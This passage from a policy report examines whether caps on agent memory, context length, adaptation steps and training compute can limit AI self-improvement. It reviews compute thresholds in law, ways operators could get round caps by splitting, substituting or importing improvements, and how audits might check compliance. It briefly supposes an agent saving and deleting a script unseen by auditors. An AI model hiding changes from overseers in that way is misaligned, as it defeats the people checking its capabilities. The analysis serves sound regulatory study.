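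The pattern varies across studies. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the loss came between 1 and 10 skills, with little change from 10 to 30, and the agent usually failed by using no skill at all. *SkillAlign* (2026) gave a newer model, MiniMax M2.7, a library of 1,000 skills for simulated household tasks. The model scored 47.9 when the software displayed every skill in full and 72.1 when it displayed compressed versions.

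An operator could therefore greatly improve an agent by changing how it displays or searches a store, even if the store stays the same size. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of this research, registries of around 80,000 skills need full-text search followed by reranking. A size cap based on experiments with simpler search methods would be too loose for an agent that searches this way.

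### Learning from examples in the context

A model can also learn a task from examples that the user puts in its context, which is called in-context learning. The effects last only if the software saves the examples. In 2022, a typical context was limited to 2,048 tokens and could hold 5 to 100 examples, according to *Structured Prompting* (2022). Longer contexts now hold hundreds or thousands.

More examples often help, but only up to a point. In *AdapShot* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 per cent with 256 examples and 73 per cent with 512. If each example takes 100 tokens, 256 examples take about 26,000. That is more than twice what the travel company's agent normally uses and a twentieth of what its model accepts.

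Putting a single example in the prompt can also produce a large gain, as the sail problem did for a small maths model. By contrast, when Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave an AppWorld agent as many training examples as would fit, its average score rose by only 3.6 points. A context cap could stop an agent from using hundreds of examples, but any cap that leaves room for an ordinary ticket would also leave room for one good example.

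### Advertised and usable context length

A model's advertised context limit can far exceed the amount of text it uses well. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *ATLAS* on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. When they extended the longest input from 128,000 tokens to a million, overall scores fell by an average of 24 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5 per cent, and GLM-4.7's, without its reasoning mode, fell by 60.5 per cent. Some models couldn't accept the longest inputs, so the software removed the middle of the text, and their losses partly reflect that missing material.

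The losses also depended on the task:

| Model and task | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, finding specific passages | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, finding specific passages | 85.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2, learning from examples | not given | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, learning from examples | not given | 98.3 |

A regulator would have reason to limit very long contexts if the concern were models learning from examples, but less reason if it were document search, which some models already do badly at that length.

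Performance can drop well before a model reaches its advertised context limit. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. In a small test in *FronTalk* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 did better in long web-design conversations with a shorter context, even one of 10,000 tokens, so in that case a cap on context length would have made the system more capable.

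### Working on material beyond the limit

Software can also let a model work on far more text than fits in its context. The simplest method is to summarise older text and continue from the summary. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests several others, including deleting old tool results, saving notes to files, and having the model write code that processes large outputs and returns only the final result.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method in which the software keeps a long text outside the model's context, and the model writes code to search it or split it up. The model then calls itself on the pieces. Each call works in a fresh context and returns only its answer, which the original call combines with the others. With this method, models handled inputs more than ten times as long as their context limits. GPT-5 scored a median of 26 per cent higher with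 recursive calls than with repeated summarising.

A short calculation shows how little a context cap restricts this. Let L be the number of tokens that one call can read and a the length of each answer. One call can combine L/a answers, so with k levels of calls below the first, the system can cover

reach = L × (L / a)^k

With L at 10,000 tokens and a at 100, one level covers a million tokens and two levels cover 100 million.

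Suppose the travel company wants a report on a week's 5,000 tickets, which total 5 million tokens, and each call is capped at 10,000 tokens. It could use 500 calls to read the tickets, five to combine their answers and one to write the report. Excluding instructions, the calls would process about 5.05 million tokens in total, only 1 per cent more than the tickets contain.

The method loses information because each call reduces 10,000 tokens to 100. It would work well for counting complaints about a hotel, but it could miss that two tickets from different days describe the same fraud. The model can return to the original text if it detects a possible connection, so the cap makes some tasks harder but not impossible. *CorpusQA* (2026) used retrieval and memory agents to test systems on collections of up to 10 million tokens, ten times the context limit of the largest models it tested directly.

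A regulator could instead cap the total tokens read across all calls in a task. This would close the gap, but it would limit computation rather than context length, and it would block ordinary long jobs.

### What a memory cap would still achieve

The best argument for capping storage is that it limits how much an agent can carry from one session to the next. A 10-kilobyte store can't hold a customer database or a long list of security holes. Like a cap on trained parameters, a storage cap limits how much a system can memorise, but not how useful the memorised material is.

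A person can also read a small store in full. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists readability as one advantage of storing experience as text instead of in weights. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read DeepSeek's 191 guidelines in about 17 minutes. The travel company's store grows by a megabyte a week. Reading one week's additions would take 12 and a half hours, and reading the whole store would take more than 600 hours. A cap of 100 kilobytes would limit a full reading to about 75 minutes.

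But a reviewer can read a harmful entry without noticing what is wrong with it. One of IBM's guidelines was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application returned five items by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. Many practice runs had supported the guideline, and a reviewer would have needed to know the application's default to see the problem. The researchers fixed it by rewording one sentence, which hardly changed the size of the store.

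The third benefit is that operators will accept regular resets of a small memory store more readily, because they lose little each time. As Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE*, an operator can correct or delete a memory without retraining the model. Clearing a store of any size returns the agent to the version that testers examined, provided that the weights and scaffold haven't changed and the agent hasn't saved anything elsewhere. Resets are better at stopping slow accumulation than quick discoveries. With curated memory, GPT-4o failed only seven of its 100 puzzles, including any it got wrong before it saved the program, so it could probably have recovered the ability within a few puzzles of a reset.

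Much of the burden of a storage cap would fall on ordinary users. If a typical customer note takes up 200 bytes, the travel company's 50 megabytes hold 250,000 notes, and a 100-kilobyte cap would leave room for 500. A company with ten times as many customers would need ten times the storage, even if its agent were no more capable.

A tight cap on memory size would also force agents to summarise, which can destroy what they have learned. In a test by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a model rewrote its 18,282-token memory as 122 tokens in a single step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no memory.

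A more sensible rule would treat customer records separately from shared lessons and code. The travel company might allow up to a kilobyte per customer, plus 100 kilobytes of lessons and scripts that a person reviews, and test the agent's capabilities whenever it adds a script. Abbas and colleagues recommend related rules on what a system may write to memory, where entries come from, when they expire and how operators delete them.

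The case for capping context length is weaker, because context doesn't carry anything between sessions by itself. A cap slightly above the 11,000 tokens that the travel company's agent uses would rarely affect its tickets, but it would make the same model much less convenient for reviewing a long contract or a large program. Recursive calls would recover some of the lost ability.

Memory is also easier to test than a change to the weights. Testers can give the agent the same problems with its memory store attached and with the store empty, and the difference in scores estimates what the memory adds. If the agent has become much better at finding security holes, testers can remove entries one at a time until they find the script or lesson responsible.

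## What training-compute thresholds show about regulating by proxy

Lawmakers have more experience with training-compute thresholds than with any other limit on the inputs to AI learning. The European Union, the United States, California and New York have all adopted them. Compute is also the strongest of the available proxies, so a problem that affects compute thresholds will probably affect caps on gradient steps or training tokens too.

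### The scaling laws behind the thresholds

Compute became the preferred measure because researchers found that it predicts a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and fitted a simple curve to their average loss:

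L = (C_c / C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C_c is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The curve held across eight orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², about 13.5 per cent. With ten times the compute, its loss falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to about 17 per cent.

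The scaling law applies when the developer picks the best model size for the budget, has plenty of data and trains in small enough batches. It must also fail eventually, because the loss can't reach zero. Training the study's largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for the standard 250,000 steps would take about 10²¹ FLOP. A regulator who applied the scaling law at 10²⁵ FLOP would be extrapolating by a factor of 10,000.

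Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the formula in 2022. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives their version as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues had relied on the early stages of training runs, and so recommended models that were too large and training that was too short. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had seen about one token per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about the same compute. Chinchilla did clearly better, although a compute threshold would treat the two models alike.

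If the developer divides the budget between parameters and tokens in the best way, the loss again depends only on compute:

L = E + K × C^(−αβ / (α + β))

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss. Many developers train smaller models on more data than is optimal for their compute, because small models are cheaper to run. The K2 Team, for example, trained its 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. The derivation in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) implies that such over-training changes the constant K but not the exponent. On Hoffmann's figures, an optimally balanced run could have matched the K2 model's loss with less than half the compute, though this extrapolates the formula well beyond the runs used to fit it.

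Regulators care about loss only as an indicator of capabilities and risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. A rule about capability gains relies on only the first two correlations, so the correlation between compute and capabilities would be 0.64.

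Compute thresholds also appealed because large training runs were expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶. A threshold at either level therefore spares most universities and start-ups. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute has properties no other input to AI shares.

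### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status in October 2026 | Fine-tuning | Inference (computing answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | in force | counts if done before release | counts only if used to make training data |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | rescinded in January 2025 | not specified | not mentioned |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | in force since January 2026 | the developer's later training counts | not mentioned |
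| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | takes effect in January 2027 | the bill first passed in 2025 also covered some distilled models | not mentioned |

The US order required developers to report on their largest models and share safety test results. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Most of California's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company that crosses the compute threshold has far fewer duties.

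The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it doesn't, which allows some false alarms to be corrected. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on a list of criteria. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of these criteria concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, in this way.

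None of these laws limits the compute that a finished model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the EU and US thresholds and Britain's emerging code of practice.

### A first filter, or the wrong measure

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use training-compute thresholds to choose which models to examine more closely, and should usually rely on tests to decide what to do next. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. User numbers are easy to count and help regulators find the platforms where harm would spread furthest, though they don't show that a platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies should trigger duties that cost less and are easier to reverse.

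*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise defends thresholds for laws that only require registration, where a false alarm does little harm. The paper acknowledges that a law restricting deployment would require weighing drawbacks and benefits more carefully, but argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects to compute thresholds themselves as well as to the numbers chosen. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and observes that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller figure. She also argues that scaling laws have reliably predicted only loss. Performance on particular tasks is often erratic, although code generation has followed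 a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude. Many published scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models.

Hooker's most vivid evidence concerns small models. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 per cent. Llama-3 8B also easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But Falcon took only about five times the compute, because Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The comparison still supports her argument, but compute failed as a predictor by much less than the difference in model size suggests.

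Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They agree that compute can't determine which safety measures a model needs, and Hooker would keep compute as one part of a wider index of risk. They disagree mainly over whether compute is good enough as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Treating it as a filter answers the complaint about false alarms, but not Hooker's complaint that capable small models will escape notice, because models below the threshold don't get that closer examination.

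Heim and Koessler propose a margin of safety to address this. Later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the original training compute would, so regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower. That margin covers the lower end of the range but not the upper end. They also expect that such improvements won't let a model overtake others trained with several orders of magnitude more compute.

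They would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They argue that scaling laws describe the original training, so no evidence supports adding fine-tuning compute to it. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the original training, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Measuring compute again for every modified copy would also burden many small developers. They would prefer to repeat capability tests periodically and for each new model family. Anyone who wants to cap adaptation can't rely on their argument for compute thresholds, because they explicitly exclude the kind of training that a deployed system undergoes.

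### How well the thresholds have held up

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as developers learn to get more from each operation. MIRI's assumption of a threefold gain each year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

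Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, also gives a figure of about four, but this is the factor by which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls each year, and part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Dividing four by 1.4 leaves a yearly factor of about 2.9 for better algorithms, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

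The table shows how a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would loosen over three years at a threefold rate and at a sixfold rate, which is slightly above the top of that interval. The costs start from $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and assume that hardware keeps getting cheaper at the same pace.

| After three years | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 27 times | 216 times |
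| Compute needed today to match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP then | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Threshold needed then to catch what 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Cost of a run at that lower threshold | about $96,000 | about $12,000 |

Lowering the threshold this far would make it much less appealing. Either figure would cover the K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model, which took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and many universities could afford a run that crossed the threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore think efficiency gains can justify lowering a threshold if the regulator worries more about missing models, or raising it if the regulator worries more about burdening small developers.

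The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has already become a looser proxy for capability, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the model's original training took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4, which is three years older and far less capable, among the models estimated to exceed it. Whether DeepSeek's model crosses the threshold depends on how much compute its later training added. An extra 1 per cent would keep the total below 10²⁵ FLOP, but an extra 14 per cent would bring it to about 1.07 × 10²⁵.

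A fixed threshold also catches more models over time, because developers keep spending more on training. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing 10²⁵ FLOP, and a handful of others that had probably passed it. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 worldwide. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold can therefore become too loose for efficient new models while covering a growing number of models well behind the frontier.

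Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one covering the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models on an index of several measures. This would keep the regulator's workload predictable. But a percentile measures how a model compares with its peers, not how dangerous it is. If every new model could find serious security holes, the regulator would still examine only the top tenth.

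Compute has also become less reliable for ranking the leading models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still current, defended thresholds partly because frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. It attributed this to OpenAI doing more reinforcement learning and other post-training on a smaller model, and expected total compute to start growing again. A threshold set well below the frontier could still have covered both models, but one set just below GPT-4.5's compute might have missed GPT-5.

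### More computing at the moment of use

Ord thinks a larger problem comes from inference compute, the computing a model does while it answers. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is below every general threshold in the table of laws. With 10,000 times the usual computing for each answer, it might perform like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which would be above all of those thresholds.

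The rule has limits, because more inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and with many methods it stops helping after a certain point. Ord notes that OpenAI had already shown its o3 model benefiting from 10,000 times as much inference compute as its smallest reasoning model used. But an operator has to pay for that compute on every task, so few users could afford to run a small model at this level all day.

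Ord doubts that regulators can simply add inference to the training-compute count, because the total would then depend on how people used the model as well as on the model itself. He considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning, but expects that this would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries.

Developers can also use inference during training, which is directly relevant to self-improvement. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In each round, the current network played 25,000 games against itself, searching many moves ahead before each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had selected. The new network could immediately play moves that the old one had needed a long search to find, and searching with the new network produced even better moves. Ord suggests that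 language-model developers could use a similar cycle to improve capabilities rapidly.

A count of gradient steps would miss most of the computation in such a loop. If the program runs the network 1,000 times for each position, at two FLOP per parameter per run, and then trains on that position once, at six FLOP per parameter, training accounts for 6 of every 2,006 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent. The EU's definition covers more of the computation because it includes the generation of synthetic training data.

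### Applying the lessons to caps on adaptation

Gradient steps and training tokens, like training compute, are easy to count before an update begins, and what a given number of them can achieve also changes as methods improve. But they lack the evidence that supports compute thresholds. Kaplan and colleagues trained every model from random weights on similar text and measured the same kind of loss, whereas deployed models start an update with different abilities, and their operators choose different data and goals.

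The original law gives a regulator no way to convert the size of an update into a gain in ability. Under the law, a small increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 per cent for each 1 per cent of compute added. The run that trained 13 parameters of a maths model used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.0015 per cent of the compute used in that model's original training. The law would predict a fall in loss of less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent, yet the model's average score on six maths tests rose by almost ten points. This doesn't contradict the law, which describes how well a model predicts ordinary text, because that may not have improved.

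Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a law for gradient steps, but it applies only after an initial period in which training settles down. Their learning rate took 3,000 steps to reach its peak, and the travel company's whole Sunday update takes only 235.

Almost anybody can also afford updates of this size. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the Sunday update costs about 40 cents and the 13-parameter run about eight dollars. Regulators of the largest training runs, by contrast, have only a few dozen well-funded developers to watch.

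The drift can also be faster than it is for compute thresholds. In the experiments with very small updates, reinforcement learning matched supervised fine-tuning with 100 to 1,000 times fewer trained parameters. Algorithms improving threefold a year would take between four and six years to make a gain that large, but a company could make an equivalent gain in one week by changing its adaptation method.

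A cap on adaptation would therefore need more frequent revision than a compute threshold. The EU can amend its threshold, but the law contains no automatic formula for doing so, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. California's law requires an annual recommendation on whether to update its definition. For adaptation, it would be better to revise the cap when the method changes than on a set date. If the travel company switched from approved replies to reinforcement learning, it would have to repeat the calibration experiments before relying on the old number.

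The EU can designate models below its threshold, and a regulator could similarly check updates that a trigger lets through. It could test a random sample of them to estimate how often the trigger gives a false pass. If none of 60 sampled updates showed a prohibited gain, and the tests were reliable, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of false passes was below 5 per cent. At the earlier price of $4,000 per comparison, testing them for one ability would cost $240,000, which is feasible if the sample is spread across many companies that use the same method.

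Regulating small updates also requires the running total described earlier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends one alongside limits on the size of computing clusters. Heim and Koessler's objection to re-measuring every modified copy is weaker when one company keeps updating its own system, because the company can add each update to the same log. The total should include the compute used to generate practice attempts, and it could reset to zero whenever the system passes a full capability test.

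The travel company's Sunday updates add up to about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year, 2.6 times as much as the 13-parameter run used. A yearly allowance large enough for routine updates would therefore also permit such a run. If the regulator instead required a test each time the total reached 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the company would have to test its agent about every 20 weeks.

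## How the limits can be circumvented and whether compliance can be checked

A running total of training compute helps a regulator only if it counts the changes that add ability and someone other than the operator can check it. Both conditions are harder to meet for a deployed agent's updates than for a huge training run.

An operator can break a cap dishonestly, for instance by leaving a training run out of the log. It can also obey the cap and still end up with a more capable AI than the cap was meant to allow. If the travel company's engineers find better training examples, the agent learns more from the same 15 million tokens. Inspections and fines may deter false logs, but they don't prevent gains from better examples. Legal avoidance falls between these two cases: a company complies with the rule but changes its methods because of it.

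### Fishing boats that kept catching more

Fisheries managers have dealt with this problem for decades. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) describes input controls as limits on the number and size of vessels, on the time they may fish, or on the product of the two. The alternative is an output control, usually a limit on the total catch.

Input controls on fishing, such as a cap on the number of boats, loosen over time because boats improve. Ten boats today will have the fishing power of 20 a generation later, according to a University of British Columbia announcement of a study by Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly. SeafoodSource, a trade news site, reports an average increase of 2 per cent a year, which doubles fishing power in about 35 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every eight months. At that rate, a fixed cap on training compute would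 loosen about 50 times as fast as a cap on boats.

The Faroe Islands' fishing limits were subject to both avoidance and ordinary technical progress. In 1996 the islands began to manage their fishery for cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish by limiting effort instead of catch. Eigaard (2010), in *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries*, reports that this change led crews who trawl in pairs to replace old vessels with modern ones of the same official capacity. The new boats towed faster and for longer, and daily catches of saithe rose by 50 per cent. On boats that fish with long lines of hooks, new hooks and line raised catches per unit of effort by 51 per cent for haddock and 26 per cent for cod, but *Fishing power increases from technological development in the Faroe Islands longline fishery* found no correlation between the arrival of this gear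 and changes in the rules. The gear would therefore probably have weakened the limits even if every skipper had supported them.

Input controls have also worked. Kennedy (2025), in *Evolution of effort and the efficacy of input controls*, studied Iceland's lumpsucker fishery. For decades Iceland limited licences, nets and fishing days instead of the catch, and the stock shows no long-term decline, though falling participation probably helped. Individual limits often restricted fishing less than they appeared to. In 2013 Iceland cut the maximum number of nets per boat from 300 to 200, but boats hauled only about 15 per cent fewer nets per trip, perhaps because many had never used the full allowance.

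Kennedy contrasts Iceland's effort limits for small coastal boats with the Faroese system, which researchers regard as a failure. The Icelandic boats used one type of gear to catch one species, and an annual survey measured how many fish there were. The Faroese fleet mixed vessels, gear and species, so the link between effort and fish killed was unclear even before technology changed it. A company that repeats one training method on one narrow model and regularly measures the result somewhat resembles the Icelandic fishery. A general-purpose agent with adjustable weights, notes and tools seems closer to the Faroese fleet. Iceland still decided in 2024 to switch to catch limits, for economic reasons.

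### Substituting, splitting and importing

In Australia's northern prawn fishery, regulators limited engine and vessel size. Kompas, Che and Grafton (2004) found that crews shifted towards an input the regulators had not limited, the length of the rope along the top of the net's mouth.

A deployed agent makes it easier to replace whatever a rule caps. If a rule caps gradient steps, the travel company can have the agent write lessons from its tickets into memory. If a rule caps memory, the engineers can build the useful scripts into the scaffold. Recursive calls get round much of a cap on context length. None of this requires bad intent. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that capability is already moving from training towards longer reasoning and scaffolds with persistent memory, so a cap on training would speed up that shift.

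A developer can get around a limit on individual changes by splitting a large change into small ones, much as people divide deposits to stay below a reporting limit. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could have been presented as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. A running total stops one company from splitting a change over time, but it doesn't stop splitting across copies or firms. Suppose the travel company runs 20 copies of its agent, has each learn from a twentieth of the tickets, and then combines their notes in one file. Each copy stays within its own limit, but the combined agent has all the lessons. The rule therefore has to count everything the copies learned toward the combined agent's limit, but no single log contains that total when the copies belong to different firms.

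An operator can also import an improvement that somebody else developed, such as a better LoRA add-on, a published skill library or a newer base model. The operator's log will record a download but no gradient steps. A regulator could require every imported component to come with a record of the compute used to make it, but many publishers won't supply one. Testing the agent after each import is more practical, because a company changes its base model deliberately, and far less often than its agent saves a note.

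### Four gaps in compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give the most detailed account of how developers could stay below a threshold without losing ability. They wrote while the US executive order was still in force, and examined four techniques:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
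| Fine-tuning | no figure; 15 per cent more compute gives a detectable gain | count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute |
| Reusing a model | up to about tenfold | cover any model whose "teacher" exceeds the threshold, or use a threshold a tenth as high |
| Expanding a model | 20 to 76 per cent | cut the thresholds by half, or by four-fifths to be cautious |
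| Extra inference | about a hundredfold; 1,000 to 10,000-fold in maths and coding | add the equivalent training compute to the total |

If a law counts only the original training run, a developer whose model is just below the threshold can fine-tune it instead of training a larger one from scratch. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left part of this loophole open, because it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

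**Reuse** includes distillation, in which one model imitates another; kickstarting, in which a new model learns from trained ones and may surpass them; and reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. One kickstarted agent took about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, then beat it by 42 per cent. The tenfold figure is a rough ceiling, though. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, only a 2.5-fold saving, while the developers of MiniMA distilled it from a Llama model with a fiftieth of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these experiments weren't designed to measure savings. They also describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. A regulator would miss this unless it also checked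 unreleased models.

Expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model, which then learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. The proposed thresholds would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU, or 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ if regulators assume the largest saving.

**Extra inference** needs no additional training. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. The benefit usually levels off beyond that, but in mathematics and coding it continues up to a million times the usual compute. Under the proposed fix, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 1,000 times its usual inference compute would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Apart from the cost of such answers, Pistillo and Villalobos see a problem with enforcement, because regulators would have to monitor how operators run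 hundreds of smaller models.

All four fixes depend on knowing which technique a developer used, so they would replace a single number with a judgement about method.

### What the 15 per cent rule measures

Pistillo and Villalobos look for the point at which fine-tuning amounts to retraining, because they don't want to count all fine-tuning. Much of it makes models safer or easier to use, and one public website alone lists over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

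They find it with the Chinchilla scaling law. In the experiments behind that law, the loss varied by about 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to compute, so they treat a 2 per cent fall as the smallest that chance probably wouldn't explain. If loss falls with compute to the power 0.15, the necessary increase in compute is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. The count applies to one run or to several together, so splitting doesn't help. It does create a cliff. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would stay below the American threshold of 10²⁶ after fine-tuning with 14 per cent more, because none of that would count. With 16 per cent more, all of it would count and the model would be over.

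The exponent of 0.15 describes only the avoidable part of the loss, which made up about an eighth of Chinchilla's total according to the scaling law's constants. Cutting the total loss by 2 per cent would therefore take roughly three times the compute, not 14.4 per cent more.

A more serious problem for a rule on adaptation is that the calculation covers only ordinary text and more training of the original kind. It estimates the compute at which a general improvement becomes visible, but not how little compute a narrow improvement needs. Pistillo and Villalobos's own evidence includes large gains from less compute. They plot test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, one trained on mathematics, that improved markedly with under 10 per cent of the original compute. They also quote a finding that one method can drastically improve performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent. The 13-parameter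 run raised maths scores by almost ten points with 0.0015 per cent, one ten-thousandth of the proposed threshold.

They treat such cases as exceptions to the rule that fine-tuning rarely changes general abilities. That is defensible for their purpose of deciding when a developer has in effect built a frontier model. But a rule on self-improvement has to catch an agent that has learned only to find security holes, and such an agent could stay far below 15 per cent.

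### Who can check

The easiest evidence to obtain is the provider's own log. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' bills are a partial second record, showing which chips a customer rented and for how long. A bill would show that the travel company had used an H100 for ten minutes on Sunday, but not whether the chip was training the agent or answering customers. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Cloud companies also don't see what their customers do on their own machines.

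Comparing stored weights is more informative, because an auditor with last week's model and this week's can see whether anything changed, and where. For large training runs, researchers propose a stronger version in which the developer saves snapshots of the weights and a record of the data, and a verifier reruns parts of the training to check whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as difficult between rival states, because both would have to trust the data centre that does the rerunning.

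Small updates are easier to check. An auditor could repeat the travel company's entire Sunday run in ten minutes for about 40 cents. If the weights matched, apart from small rounding differences, the logged data and settings would account for the whole update. The auditor could also compare copies of the memory store and read the differences. These checks would work well for a company that wants to comply, but they wouldn't reveal a second version of the agent on another computer. They also wouldn't reveal a script that the agent saved on Tuesday and deleted on Friday, unless the store kept a permanent record of every write.

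Auditors on site can look for such things, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But visits take too much labour to be continuous. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need no new technology, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Whistleblowing is therefore less likely to expose the Sunday update, which one engineer can run, than a frontier training run, which involves a large staff.

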